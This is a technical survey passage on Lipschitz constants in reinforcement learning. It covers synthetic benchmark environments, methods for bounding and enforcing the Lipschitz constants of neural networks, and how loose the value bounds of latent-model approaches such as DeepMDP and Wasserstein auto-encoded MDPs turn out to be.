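*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) constructs test environments whose Lipschitz constant is known from the design. The state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. At each step the environment adds a fixed offset and a weighted combination of the action's components, then folds the result back into that range with a triangle wave, a zigzag with slopes of 2 and −2. For a fixed action, two nearby states therefore end up twice as far apart, so $K_P=2$. For states and actions together, the paper gives the bound $2\max(1,\lVert W\rVert)$, where $\lVert W\rVert$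 is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a change in the action. This bound holds if the distance between two state–action pairs is the sum of the state distance and the action distance. Under Euclidean distance the constant is $2\sqrt{1+\lVert W\rVert^2}$, which is 2.83 instead of 2 when $\lVert W\rVert=1$.

Pleiss and colleagues describe the bound as a guarantee of smooth, predictable transitions, which is true only for one step. Under a fixed sequence of actions, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.64 in six steps. The condition $\gamma K_P<1$ also fails for any $\gamma$ of 0.5 or more.

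The reward measures how closely the agent's action matches that of a known optimal policy, which is a fixed neural network. Each layer of the network can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 1.38. In the experiments, the policy's Lipschitz constant can therefore be as large as 25 with 10 layers and about ten million with 50 layers, and the reward can change correspondingly fast with the state. An optional threshold sets all rewards below a chosen level to zero. This makes the reward discontinuous, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

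These environments could be used to check estimators because the Lipschitz constant of their dynamics is known, but the check would be easy. The slope is 2 almost everywhere, so a single pair of nearby samples is usually enough to find it. A harder test would need a system that reaches its known constant only in a tiny part of its state space.

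## Bounding and enforcing the Lipschitz constants of neural networks

A neural network's output is an explicit function of its input and weights, so an engineer who has the weights can calculate an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant over all inputs, including untested ones. This works for a learned dynamics model, a policy network or a value network. It does not work for the real robot, because recorded transitions cover only the states the robot has visited and can miss a steep region between them.

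### The product of layer constants

A feed-forward network applies its layers in turn. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a fixed vector called the bias, and passes each resulting number through an activation function. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. When one function follows another, their Lipschitz constants multiply at worst. Adding a bias leaves distances unchanged, and ReLU and most other activations have a constant of 1, so for $L$ layers

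$$K(f)\le\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_L\|.$$

Under Euclidean distance, $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, compute it with the power method, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector, rescaling each time, until the vector aligns with the direction of greatest stretch. They obtain these products by automatic differentiation, so the method also works for convolutional layers, whose full matrices are too large to write down. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a certificate needs a small margin added to it.

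The product can be far too large. A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute the identity function:

$$x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the identity, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both of its weight matrices have entries 1 and −1 and therefore norm $\sqrt2$, which makes the product bound 2. The bound is loose because it allows for both hidden units being active at once, while at most one is active for any input. Composing ten such networks still gives the identity, but the product bound grows to 1,024.

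*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. If $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$, then $z$ is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is a million.

Trained networks show the same effect. Scaman and Virmaux fitted ReLU networks with 20 units per layer to a random smooth function of two variables. Because these networks have only two inputs, a fine grid search comes close to the true Lipschitz constant.

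| Layers | Product bound | Tighter estimate (SeqLip) | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is exact only if the activation maps the direction that one layer stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip estimate accounts for the misalignment between neighbouring layers. In the ideal case, where each layer stretches one random direction far more than any other, the estimate is smaller than the product by a factor of about $\pi$ per activation layer. On the image classifier AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million. For large networks, SeqLip uses a greedy search whose result may fall below the true constant, so it does not provide a certified upper bound.

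### Why nobody computes the constant exactly

A ReLU network is linear within any region where no unit switches on or off, so its Lipschitz constant there is easy to compute. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on–off patterns, and it is hard to know which of them occur and which is steepest. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020) shows that, for two common non-Euclidean distances, it is hard even to approximate the constant within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the input dimension.

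These results concern the worst case, and small networks are often tractable. A program can split the input region into boxes and determine which units stay on or off within each box. In the identity network, both units can be on or off over the interval from −1 to 1, which gives a bound of 2. If the interval is split at 0, only one unit is active on each side, so the bound is 1 on both halves and therefore on the whole interval. Exact methods keep splitting until the bound is tight enough, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially. A bound that holds only on a region is enough for a guarantee if the model's states can't leave that region.

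### Certificates by semidefinite programming

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) introduced LipSDP, which, unlike the product bound, uses the fact that the usual activations never decrease. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by $u$, its output changes by some $v$ between 0 and $u$, so $v(u-v)\ge 0$ whatever the sign of $u$.

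Take a network with one hidden layer, and let its input change by $\Delta x$ and its output by $\Delta f$. Suppose we can find a number $\rho$ and non-negative multipliers $t_i$, one per hidden unit, such that

$$\rho\,|\Delta x|^2-|\Delta f|^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i t_i\,v_i(u_i-v_i)$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and the $v_i$, even values that the network could never produce. In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative, so $|\Delta f|\le\sqrt\rho\,|\Delta x|$. Both sides are quadratic. The inequality therefore holds for all values exactly when a certain matrix, whose entries depend linearly on $\rho$ and the multipliers, has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest such $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to the global optimum.

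For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, the values $\rho=t_1=t_2=1$ satisfy the inequality, because the left side minus the right side is $(\Delta x-v_1-v_2)^2$. This proves that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is its true value.

| Network | True constant | Product bound | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
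| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows are loose because the program doesn't include biases, which cancel when we subtract one input from another. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has the same weights as the identity network, but its slope between −1 and 1 is 2. Any method that ignores biases must therefore return at least 2 for both networks. Kuang and colleagues prove that this looseness can grow in proportion to the width of a ReLU or tanh layer.

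Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of the program: one with a multiplier for each layer, one with a multiplier for each unit, and the most accurate, which also couples pairs of units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved the coupled version in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. Their counterexample has two tanh units and closely follows a cosine curve, whose steepest slope is 1, yet the coupled program certifies a constant arbitrarily close to zero. The other two versions remain valid. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, refers to the original lemma for the set of allowed multipliers, so the error is easy to repeat.

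Fazlyab and colleagues found that their per-unit bounds were tighter than those of earlier methods on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They report that the bounds come close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. This norm is not a lower bound in general, because Kuang and colleagues' network has a constant of 0 but a product of a million. However, it is the slope the network would have if its biases kept every unit active, so a method that ignores biases cannot give a valid bound below it.

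### Larger networks

With one multiplier per unit, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. They also handled 50,000 units in 12 minutes, but only by splitting the network into blocks of five layers and multiplying the blocks' constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the one large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones and loses no accuracy.

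A later method, ECLipsE, works through the network one layer at a time, and its variant ECLipsE-Fast replaces the semidefinite programs with a formula. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, generalize this formula by giving each layer a free parameter $c$ between 0 and 2. They show that the ECLipsE-Fast choice, $c=1$, is not always best. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, their formula gives a bound of $\sqrt{2/c}$, which is 1.41 for $c=1$ and 1.03 for $c=1.9$. The formula sets each layer's multipliers without using the layers that follow, so they recommend combining several formulas.

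Rescaling hidden units gives part of the gain from semidefinite programming with less computation. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose one unit has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 100, another has incoming weight 100 and outgoing weight 1, and each connects its own input to its own output. The true constant is 100, but the product bound is 10,000. If we rescale the units so that all four weights are 10, the product bound falls to 100.

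Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer network for handwritten digits, which lowered the product bound from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached a bound of 17.9 in nearly five minutes. Both bounds are valid, but they are far above the value of about 1.01 that the condition $\gamma K<1$ requires of a dynamics model when $\gamma=0.99$. A network trained without a constraint on its Lipschitz constant will rarely meet that condition.

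### Clipping and normalising weights

Much of the work on enforcing a Lipschitz constant comes from research on generative adversarial networks, where one network produces artificial images and another, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between these and real images. This estimate relies on Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which requires the critic's Lipschitz constant to be at most 1.

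Weight clipping forces every weight back into the range from $-k$ to $k$ after each training step. A layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs then has a spectral norm of at most $k\sqrt{mn}$. This bound always holds, but clipping also rules out many matrices that satisfy it. For a layer of 100 inputs and 100 outputs, $k=0.01$ ensures a norm of at most 1. The only allowed matrices that reach this limit have rank one and all entries at $\pm0.01$, so they map every input orthogonal to a single direction to zero. The identity matrix also has norm 1, but clipping excludes it because its diagonal weights are 1.

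Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that the layer's constant is 1. Multiplying the output by a number $c$ then gives the whole network a constant of at most $c$. Training code usually runs only one or a few steps of the power method per update to estimate the norm. This underestimates it, so the layers' constants can end up slightly above 1. If the estimate is 1 per cent too low in each of ten layers, the network's constant may be as high as 1.11. Recomputing the norms accurately after training fixes this.

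Normalisation is also loose because it relies on the product bound. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$, and its layers have norm $\sqrt2$ each. After normalisation it computes $|x|/2$, which has Lipschitz constant 1/2, although the bound allows 1. No ReLU network with layer norms of at most 1 can compute $|x|$. For such a network to have slope 1 or −1 at some input, every layer must preserve the length of the change it receives, so every unit that carries part of the change must be active. If this holds at all inputs, no such unit ever switches off and the network is linear.

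### The gradient penalty

The gradient penalty leaves the weights free and adds a term to the training loss,

$$\lambda\cdot\text{average of }\big(|\nabla f(x)|-1\big)^2,$$

over sampled points $x$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. It pushes the slope at those points towards 1, from below as well as from above. There is a reason for this in a critic, since the best critic has slope 1 along the paths on which mass travels. But the cart under its policy of moving halfway towards 0.8 has a closed-loop constant of 0.5, and a model of it with this penalty would learn too steep a slope. A one-sided penalty, which acts only on slopes above the limit, avoids that problem.

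Neither version certifies a bound on the Lipschitz constant. The penalty is traded off against the rest of the loss, and even a penalty of zero doesn't bound the slope between the samples, which can miss a steep region just as recorded transitions can. But the penalty can produce a network that has a smaller certified bound when one is computed afterwards.

### Constraints that hold by construction

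GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces ReLU with an activation that sorts the units' values within small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of small changes in its input, whereas ReLU can shrink them. The weight matrices must have norm 1, and ideally they preserve the length of every vector. For the function $|x|$, the first layer sends $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting turns this into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a second layer with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ returns $|x|$. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is also the true Lipschitz constant of $|x|$. The guarantee holds at every input and throughout training, provided the software keeps the norms at 1.

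Pauli and colleagues build the semidefinite certificate into training. Their algorithm keeps two copies of the weights and pulls them together as it trains. The first copy is updated to reduce the training loss, and the second always satisfies the matrix condition for a Lipschitz constant chosen in advance. The guarantee applies to the second copy, so that is the copy to deploy. They warn that the fit generally gets worse as the permitted constant shrinks. A later design called Sandwich computes the weights from free parameters, using formulas that satisfy the condition for any parameter values, so it needs no second copy.

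Kuang and colleagues return to the product bound, using an activation that maps each number $x$ to the pair $(\cos x,\sin x)$. This activation preserves the length of small changes at every input, so no unit can go dead. It also removes the need for biases. For example, $\sin x+\sin(x+\pi)$ is always 0, although its weights give a bound of 2 on the slope. Without biases, the same sum is written as a combination of $\cos x$ and $\sin x$ with zero weights. They report a better fit than Sandwich and three other designs in most of their classification tests at the same limit on the Lipschitz constant. Their results suggest that the extreme looseness of the bound on ordinary networks overstates the problem, because a network trained under the bound learns weights for which it is less loose.

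### What a smaller constant costs

None of these designs can make a steep function flat without error. Suppose the real system moves two states that are $d$ apart to positions $Kd$ apart, and the model has a smaller constant $k$. The model's two predictions are at most $kd$ apart, so its errors at the two states add up to at least $(K-k)d$, and hence

$$L_P\ge\tfrac12(K-k)\,d,$$

where $L_P$ is the largest transition loss. More data or a larger network cannot reduce this error.

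For example, suppose the real system multiplies a position between −1 and 1 by 1.1 at each step and caps it at ±1, with the position as reward and $\gamma=0.95$. Any model with Lipschitz constant 1 has an error $L_P$ of at least 0.091, and the model that leaves the position unchanged reaches this minimum. Its value function has $K_V=20$, so the DeepMDP bound is $0.95\times20\times0.091/0.05\approx 35$. The constraint makes $K_V$ finite, but the model error it forces leaves the bound nearly worthless, since values lie between −20 and 20.

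### Constrained dynamics models

Asadi and colleagues tested whether limiting the weights helps in two small control tasks that were standard in 2018. For Cart Pole, they trained networks on 15,000 recorded transitions and kept all weights below a limit $k$. For each $k$, they trained 20 models and kept the one with the median validation error. They then trained a policy entirely inside that model, using the environment's true reward, and measured its performance in the real environment. For Pendulum, where the goal is to swing up a pole, they used 10,000 transitions and a different learning algorithm.

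In both tasks an intermediate limit gave the best policy. The paper presents the scores as curves and attributes the gain to smaller compounding errors. This is plausible, but small weights also reduce overfitting in ordinary prediction, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The inequality for $L_P$ predicts the loss of performance at tight limits. The standard Cart Pole dynamics stretch some differences between states by a factor of 1.079 per step, so for some pairs of states, a model with constant 1 must be wrong on at least one of the two by at least 0.039 times the distance between them.

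Asadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test without a control task. They drew 30 points from each of five functions on the interval from −2 to 2 and trained five networks to recover the functions, without labels showing which function each point came from. The final error was lowest at an intermediate limit on the Lipschitz constant. The steepest function was $x^2$, whose slope has magnitude 4 at the ends of the interval, so networks with a Lipschitz constant below 4 could not represent it.

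In a third experiment, a grid world with two randomly moving ghosts, a model made of several deterministic functions led to better plans than a table of transition counts or a model that predicts the average next state. This result supports representing randomness with several deterministic functions more than it supports limiting the Lipschitz constant. All of these problems are small, and Asadi and colleagues name larger ones as important future work.

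Many learned models predict the change in state, so that the next state is $s+g(s,a)$, where $g$ is the network. If $g$ has constant $K_g$ in the state, adding the constants of the two terms gives a bound of $1+K_g$, which is never below 1, even when the true constant is. For the cart under its policy, this bound is 1.5, equal to the sum $K_P+K_\pi K_P^a$, although the closed-loop constant is 0.5. A semidefinite program that treats the model and the policy as one network can, in principle, account for how the predicted changes partly cancel the difference between two states, but multiplying or adding separate constants can't.

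### Constrained value and policy networks

In the DeepMDP bound, $K_V$ belongs to the policy's actual value function in the model. A value network only approximates that function, and limiting the network's slope does not limit the function's. The network is still useful if its largest error $e$ over all model states is small. Its averages under the real and predicted next-state distributions differ by at most $K L_P$, where $K$ is the network's constant, and replacing the network with the actual value function adds at most $e$ for each distribution. The bound becomes

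$$\frac{L_R+\gamma\,(K L_P+2e)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the cart with $K=5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an error of $e=0.1$ raises the bound from 0.45 to 2.25. A tighter limit on $K$ lowers the term that depends on $K$, but raises the term that depends on $e$ if the actual value function is steeper than the limit. Where the value function jumps, $e$ is at least half the height of the jump for any Lipschitz network.

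Limiting the policy's constant $K_\pi$ reduces the sum $K_P+K_\pi K_P^a$, which bounds the closed-loop constant, and keeps a robot's commands from changing abruptly when its sensors are noisy. But it can also rule out the best policy. For example, the best policy for the robot between the two charging stations jumps at position 0. Any continuous policy that heads for the left-hand station from the left and the right-hand one from the right must command zero displacement somewhere in between, and a robot that starts there never moves. If that point is position 0 and $\gamma=0.9$, the robot's value there is −10, compared with about −4.1 under the best policy.

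## Encoders and latent models: which parts must be Lipschitz

A latent model has an encoder $\phi$, and a reward function $\bar R$ and a transition function $\bar P$ on latent states. A latent policy chooses the actions, and training often adds a critic to estimate the Wasserstein distance in $L_P$. The DeepMDP bound requires a Lipschitz constant for only some of these networks. This matters because limiting a network's Lipschitz constant makes it less accurate wherever the function it has to learn is steeper than the limit.

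### The encoder

The bound holds for any encoder, Lipschitz or not, because $L_P$ and $K_V$ involve only distances between latent states, and the proof uses no distances between real states.

Suppose an encoder rounds the cart's position down to a multiple of 0.1. It maps positions 0.2999 and 0.3 to the latent states 0.2 and 0.3, so a difference of 0.0001 becomes 0.1. The ratio grows without limit as the first position gets closer to 0.3, so the encoder isn't Lipschitz. The bound still holds, but the rounding raises the transition loss, because the model can't predict from the latent state whether a cart between 0.2 and 0.3 is about to leave that cell.

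An encoder may also merge states that lie far apart. Gelada and colleagues trained one on images of DonutWorld, a simulated circular track. In a version with four identical tracks, the encoder gave almost the same latent state to matching positions on all four. This loses nothing, because matching positions have the same rewards and the same future.

Merging states does harm when their expected returns differ. In the extreme case, the encoder maps every state to a single point, which makes $L_P$ zero. The model then has only one reward per action. If the real rewards for some action range from 0 to 1, the largest reward loss $L_R$ is at least 0.5 and the bound is at least $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, half the range of possible values. Gelada and colleagues found that training tends to reach this collapsed encoder early and stay for a while, since leaving it raises the transition loss before the reward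 loss falls.

A Lipschitz encoder is useful for a different claim, that nearby real states have similar real values. For any two real states, Gelada and colleagues prove that

$$|Q(s_1,a)-Q(s_2,a)|\le K_V\,\bar d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big)+2\,\frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar d$ is the distance between latent states. Replacing each real value with the model's value costs one value bound, which explains the factor of 2, and the model's two values differ by at most $K_V$ times the latent distance. If the encoder has a Lipschitz constant $K_\phi$, the latent distance is at most $K_\phi\,d(s_1,s_2)$. The real value function is then Lipschitz apart from a fixed remainder, which leaves room for any jumps it has.

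### The latent reward and the latent transitions

The Lipschitz constants of $\bar R$ and $\bar P$ enter the bound only through $K_V$. The losses compare the model with the real environment one state at a time, so they don't depend on how either varies between states. If $\gamma K_P<1$, then $K_V$ is at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$, so one way to bound $K_V$ is to limit the Lipschitz constants of the two networks. If the model has finitely many latent states, an engineer can find $K_V$ more directly by computing the value function for a fixed policy and taking the largest ratio of value difference to distance over all pairs of states. This works whatever the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the transitions.

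In a continuous latent space, a jump in $\bar R$ usually makes the value function jump too, since the immediate reward is part of the value. A jump in $\bar P$ does so only if the states on either side of it lead to different values. The robot between two charging stations has a jump in its transitions under its best policy, but its value function is still Lipschitz. A jump in a suboptimal latent policy can also make that policy's value function jump.

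### Rescaling the latent space

The encoder sets the scale of the latent space, so it can reduce the transition loss by shrinking that space, without improving the bound. Multiplying every latent state by 0.01 makes $L_P$ 100 times smaller, but because this only changes the unit of distance, $K_R$ and $K_V$ become 100 times larger and $K_P$ stays the same. For the cart, $L_P$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and $K_V$ rises from 5 to 500, so the bound at $\gamma=0.9$ stays at 0.45.

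Rescaling the latent space therefore cannot reduce the product $K_V L_P$. The transition loss alone is a poor measure of model quality because it can fall during training simply as the latent space shrinks. Limiting $K_R$ to 1 prevents this, because two latent states whose rewards differ by 1 must then lie at least 1 apart. If $K_P$ is also at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, then $K_V$ is at most 100, and the bound multiplies the transition loss by 9,900.

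Stretching some coordinates more than others, as for the coasting body, can change the product.

One can also choose a latent distance that reflects behaviour, which makes values Lipschitz by construction. A bisimulation metric defines the distance $\tilde d$ between two states through their rewards and their next states:

$$\tilde d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W_{\tilde d}\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

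The Wasserstein distance on the right uses $\tilde d$ itself, and exactly one $\tilde d$ solves the equation. The optimal values of $s_1$ and $s_2$ then differ by at most $\tilde d(s_1,s_2)/(1-\gamma)$. This bound needs no condition on how fast trajectories separate, because states with diverging futures are already far apart under the metric. Computing such a metric requires the real dynamics, and Gelada and colleagues note that the amount of computation had kept it from being used on large problems.

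### The critic

The critic has to be Lipschitz because training uses it to measure $L_P$ through duality. This means searching the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 for the one whose averages under the two distributions being compared differ most. The critic isn't part of the model and doesn't appear in the value bound.

A critic whose slope stays within the limit of 1 but misses the maximum gives an estimate that is too low. Suppose the cart's model is always wrong by exactly 0.01 and the critic reaches a slope of only 0.6. The estimated loss is 0.006, and with $K_V=5$ and $\gamma=0.9$ the computed bound is 0.27 instead of 0.45. A real value gap of 0.4 would then violate the computed bound, although every step after the estimate was correct. A critic whose slope exceeds 1 can give an estimate that is too high, but the upper bound still holds. The gradient penalty only encourages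 a slope of 1 at sampled points, so either error is possible, and the estimate doesn't show which one occurred.

Because $L_P$ is an average of Wasserstein distances over many states, the critic must also adapt to the current state. Suppose the model's prediction is 0.01 too far right in half of the states and 0.01 too far left in the other half. A critic that looks only at the next state and has a constant slope finds errors of $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, which cancel to give an estimate of 0. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) therefore also gives the critic the current state and action, and proves that the best such critic attains the average Wasserstein distance exactly. This critic has to be Lipschitz only in the next latent state and may change arbitrarily fast with the current one. In practice, the network has to learn the direction of the model's error in each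 state while the model keeps changing. The paper reports settings with 5 to 20 critic updates per model update.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) estimates $L_P$ by drawing a next state from the model, encoding the real next state, and averaging the distance between the two. This average can overestimate $L_P$ but never underestimate it, because it pairs outcomes at random, while $L_P$ uses the pairing with the smallest average distance.

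This estimate is exact if the model is deterministic but too high if the model is random. For example, if the system and the model both move to either of two states, 1 apart, with equal probability, the Wasserstein distance is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

The estimate can also mislead training. Suppose a cart slips in some state with probability 0.3, and the latent states for slipping and not slipping are 1 apart. If the model predicts a slip with probability $p$, the average distance is

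$$0.7\,p+0.3\,(1-p)=0.3+0.4\,p.$$

The correct model, with $p=0.3$, has a loss of 0.42. A model in which the cart never slips has a loss of 0.3, so minimising the estimate removes the hazard from the model. The bound is still valid for that model, whose true $L_P$ is 0.3, but it can't be used to certify anything about slipping.

### Three designs

| | DeepMDP | Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP | Deep SPI |
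|---|---|---|---|
| Latent states | Continuous | Finitely many | Continuous |
| Transition loss in training | Distance to a single prediction | Critic | Average distance to predictions |
| Lipschitz limit on the model | Gradient penalty | Automatic | GroupSort networks |
| Policies that the average bound covers | The policy that visits the states | The latent policy | Policies close to the one that gathered the data |

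Gelada and colleagues avoid the critic by assuming that both the system and the model are deterministic, which reduces the Wasserstein distance to the ordinary distance between two points. Only the model needs to be deterministic, because there is only one way to move a distribution onto a single point, and the Wasserstein distance is then the average distance to that point. But when the real system is random, a deterministic model can't reduce this loss to zero.

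The DeepMDP paper limits $K_R$ and $K_P$, the Lipschitz constants of the latent reward and transition networks, with a gradient penalty on both networks. This doesn't guarantee the constants between the sampled points. The paper trains the model alongside an existing learning algorithm on 60 Atari games, with a shared encoder, and scores improved on nearly all games. The results depended heavily on the architecture of the transition network, and a single convolutional layer worked best. These experiments support using the reward and transition losses to learn good representations. They don't test the value bound, because the learning algorithm learned its values from real gameplay, not from the model.

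Gelada and colleagues also point out why Atari is a hard case for a bound of this kind. In Pong, the value depends on whether the paddle reaches the ball in time, so with deterministic dynamics the optimal value would be a step function of the paddle's position. Random disturbances, such as occasionally repeating the previous action, smooth the step but leave it steep.

### Discrete latent states

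Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs start from a policy already trained by another algorithm. Training produces a finite latent model and a latent policy that imitates the original, and a model checker can analyse both. A latent state is a string of bits. Some of them copy the real state's safety labels, such as "unsafe angle", so the encoder never merges a safe state with an unsafe one. A network computes the remaining bits by thresholding its outputs at zero, which makes the encoder discontinuous.

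On a finite set of states, one can use the 0–1 distance. For rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $K_R$ is then at most $2R_{\max}$. The Wasserstein distance becomes total variation, which never exceeds 1, so $K_P$ is at most 1 and the condition $\gamma K_P<1$ holds for every discount factor below 1. These bounds hold without a penalty or a special architecture for any network.

The constants are finite because the distance no longer measures how close two states are, but this increases the loss $L_P$. Suppose the encoder again rounds the cart's position down to a multiple of 0.1, and the cart moves 0.03 to the right at every step. The cart leaves its cell in about three steps out of ten. The model receives only the cell, so it assigns a single probability $p$ to leaving. Its average loss is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$, the same expression as for the slipping cart. The loss is smallest at $p=0$,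 where it equals 0.3 and the model predicts that the cart never moves.

In that model the probability of hitting the wall at position 1 is 0. The real cart, starting from 0, hits it after 34 steps, which gives a discounted probability of $0.99^{34}\approx0.71$. The bound still holds because it allows a gap of about 30. To guard against frozen models, Delgrange and colleagues add a term to the training loss that compares how often the latent model and the encoded real system visit each state in the long run.

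Using more latent states doesn't reliably help. With cells 0.02 wide, the cart moves one and a half cells per step, and the model's loss is 0.5. With cells 0.01 wide, it moves exactly three cells, and the loss is 0. Under the ordinary distance between cells, however, the best prediction is off by at most half a cell width, so its error shrinks as the cells get smaller.

A threshold has no useful gradient, so during training Delgrange and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve whose steepness depends on a temperature $\lambda$. They restore the threshold for verification and deployment. Two smoothed bits with values 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.02 apart, but rounding sends them to 0 and 1. They prove that a smoothed version of the 0–1 distance is at most $1/\lambda$ times the ordinary distance. This factor is 1.5 at $\lambda=2/3$, the temperature they usually chose for the encoder, but it is 100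 at $\lambda=0.01$ and grows without bound as $\lambda$ approaches 0. A small training loss therefore doesn't ensure a small loss after rounding. For the published results, they estimated $L_R$ and $L_P$ separately from the critic, using a method that gives high-probability upper bounds.

### What the published losses certify

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks with $\gamma=0.99$, computing the discounted probability of failure in the latent model for each. Failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole, not reaching the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, not landing safely in LunarLander, and ending the episode outside the safe region in Pendulum.

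A discounted probability lies between 0 and 1, so its $K_V$ is at most 1 under the 0–1 distance. The reward loss drops out because the labels that define failure are exact. The value bound is then $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99\,L_P$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper reports the losses but does not insert them into this formula. The fourth column of the table gives the resulting bounds.

| Task | Latent states | Upper limit on $L_P$ | $99\,L_P$ | Failure probability in the latent model |
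|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

For CartPole, the theorem bounds the real failure probability by $0.032+40$. Probabilities never exceed 1, so this bound gives no information, and neither do the bounds for the other four tasks. LunarLander has the most accurate model, but its bound is still 13 times too large to rule anything out. A bound of 0.05 would require an $L_P$ of about 0.0005, which is 260 times smaller than the loss for LunarLander and 800 times smaller than that for CartPole. Shortening the horizon to $\gamma=0.9$ would reduce the factor from 99 to 9, but the bound for LunarLander would still be about 1.2.

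These figures hold only on average over the states that the latent policy visits, and a bound for the starting state would be even larger.

The failure probabilities in the last column describe the latent models. Value iteration, which applies the equation for the value function repeatedly until the numbers settle, computes them to high precision. They would carry over to the real tasks only if the models were far more accurate in total variation. A model that leaves out the motion leading to a failure can have a verified failure probability of 0, as in the frozen cart example.

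Discounting also makes the probabilities look smaller. In Acrobot, the agent fails by not reaching the goal before the time limit, which is 500 steps in the standard version. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066, so even a policy that fails every time has a discounted failure probability below 0.007. The verified value of 0.002 is about a third of that. In CartPole, a failure at step 200 would have a weight of 0.13, so a discounted probability of 0.032 could mean that almost one episode in four fails.

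Running the policies in the real tasks gives better evidence about those tasks. The latent policies recovered the rewards of the original policies. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the average discounted reward from real runs with the value computed in the latent model. The two differed by 0.04 in LunarLander and 3.7 in CartPole. The reward version of the bound for CartPole is about 4,000, since $K_V$ can then be as large as 100, so the models were much closer to reality on these measurements than the theorem can guarantee. But an average reward over sampled runs can't replace a bound on rare failures.

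### Deep SPI: a bound for policies that have not gathered data

Average losses measured under one policy say little about a very different one. Delgrange and colleagues address this problem in *Deep SPI*, where SPI stands for safe policy improvement, meaning updates that don't make a policy much worse. They restrict how far the new policy may depart from the old one. Let $D$ be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the new and the old probability of an action. If the closed-loop constant of the latent model under the new policy is below $1/\gamma$, and $D$ is also below $1/\gamma$, they prove that

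$$\big|V(s_0)-\bar V(\phi(s_0))\big|\le N\,\frac{L_R/\gamma+K_V L_P}{1/D-\gamma}.$$

Here $V$ and $\bar V$ are the values of the new policy in the real system and in the model, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $N$ is the average number of steps in an episode under the old policy. The losses are averages over the states and actions that the old policy visits. The theorem also assumes that $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2 and that no action's probability falls too far under the new policy.

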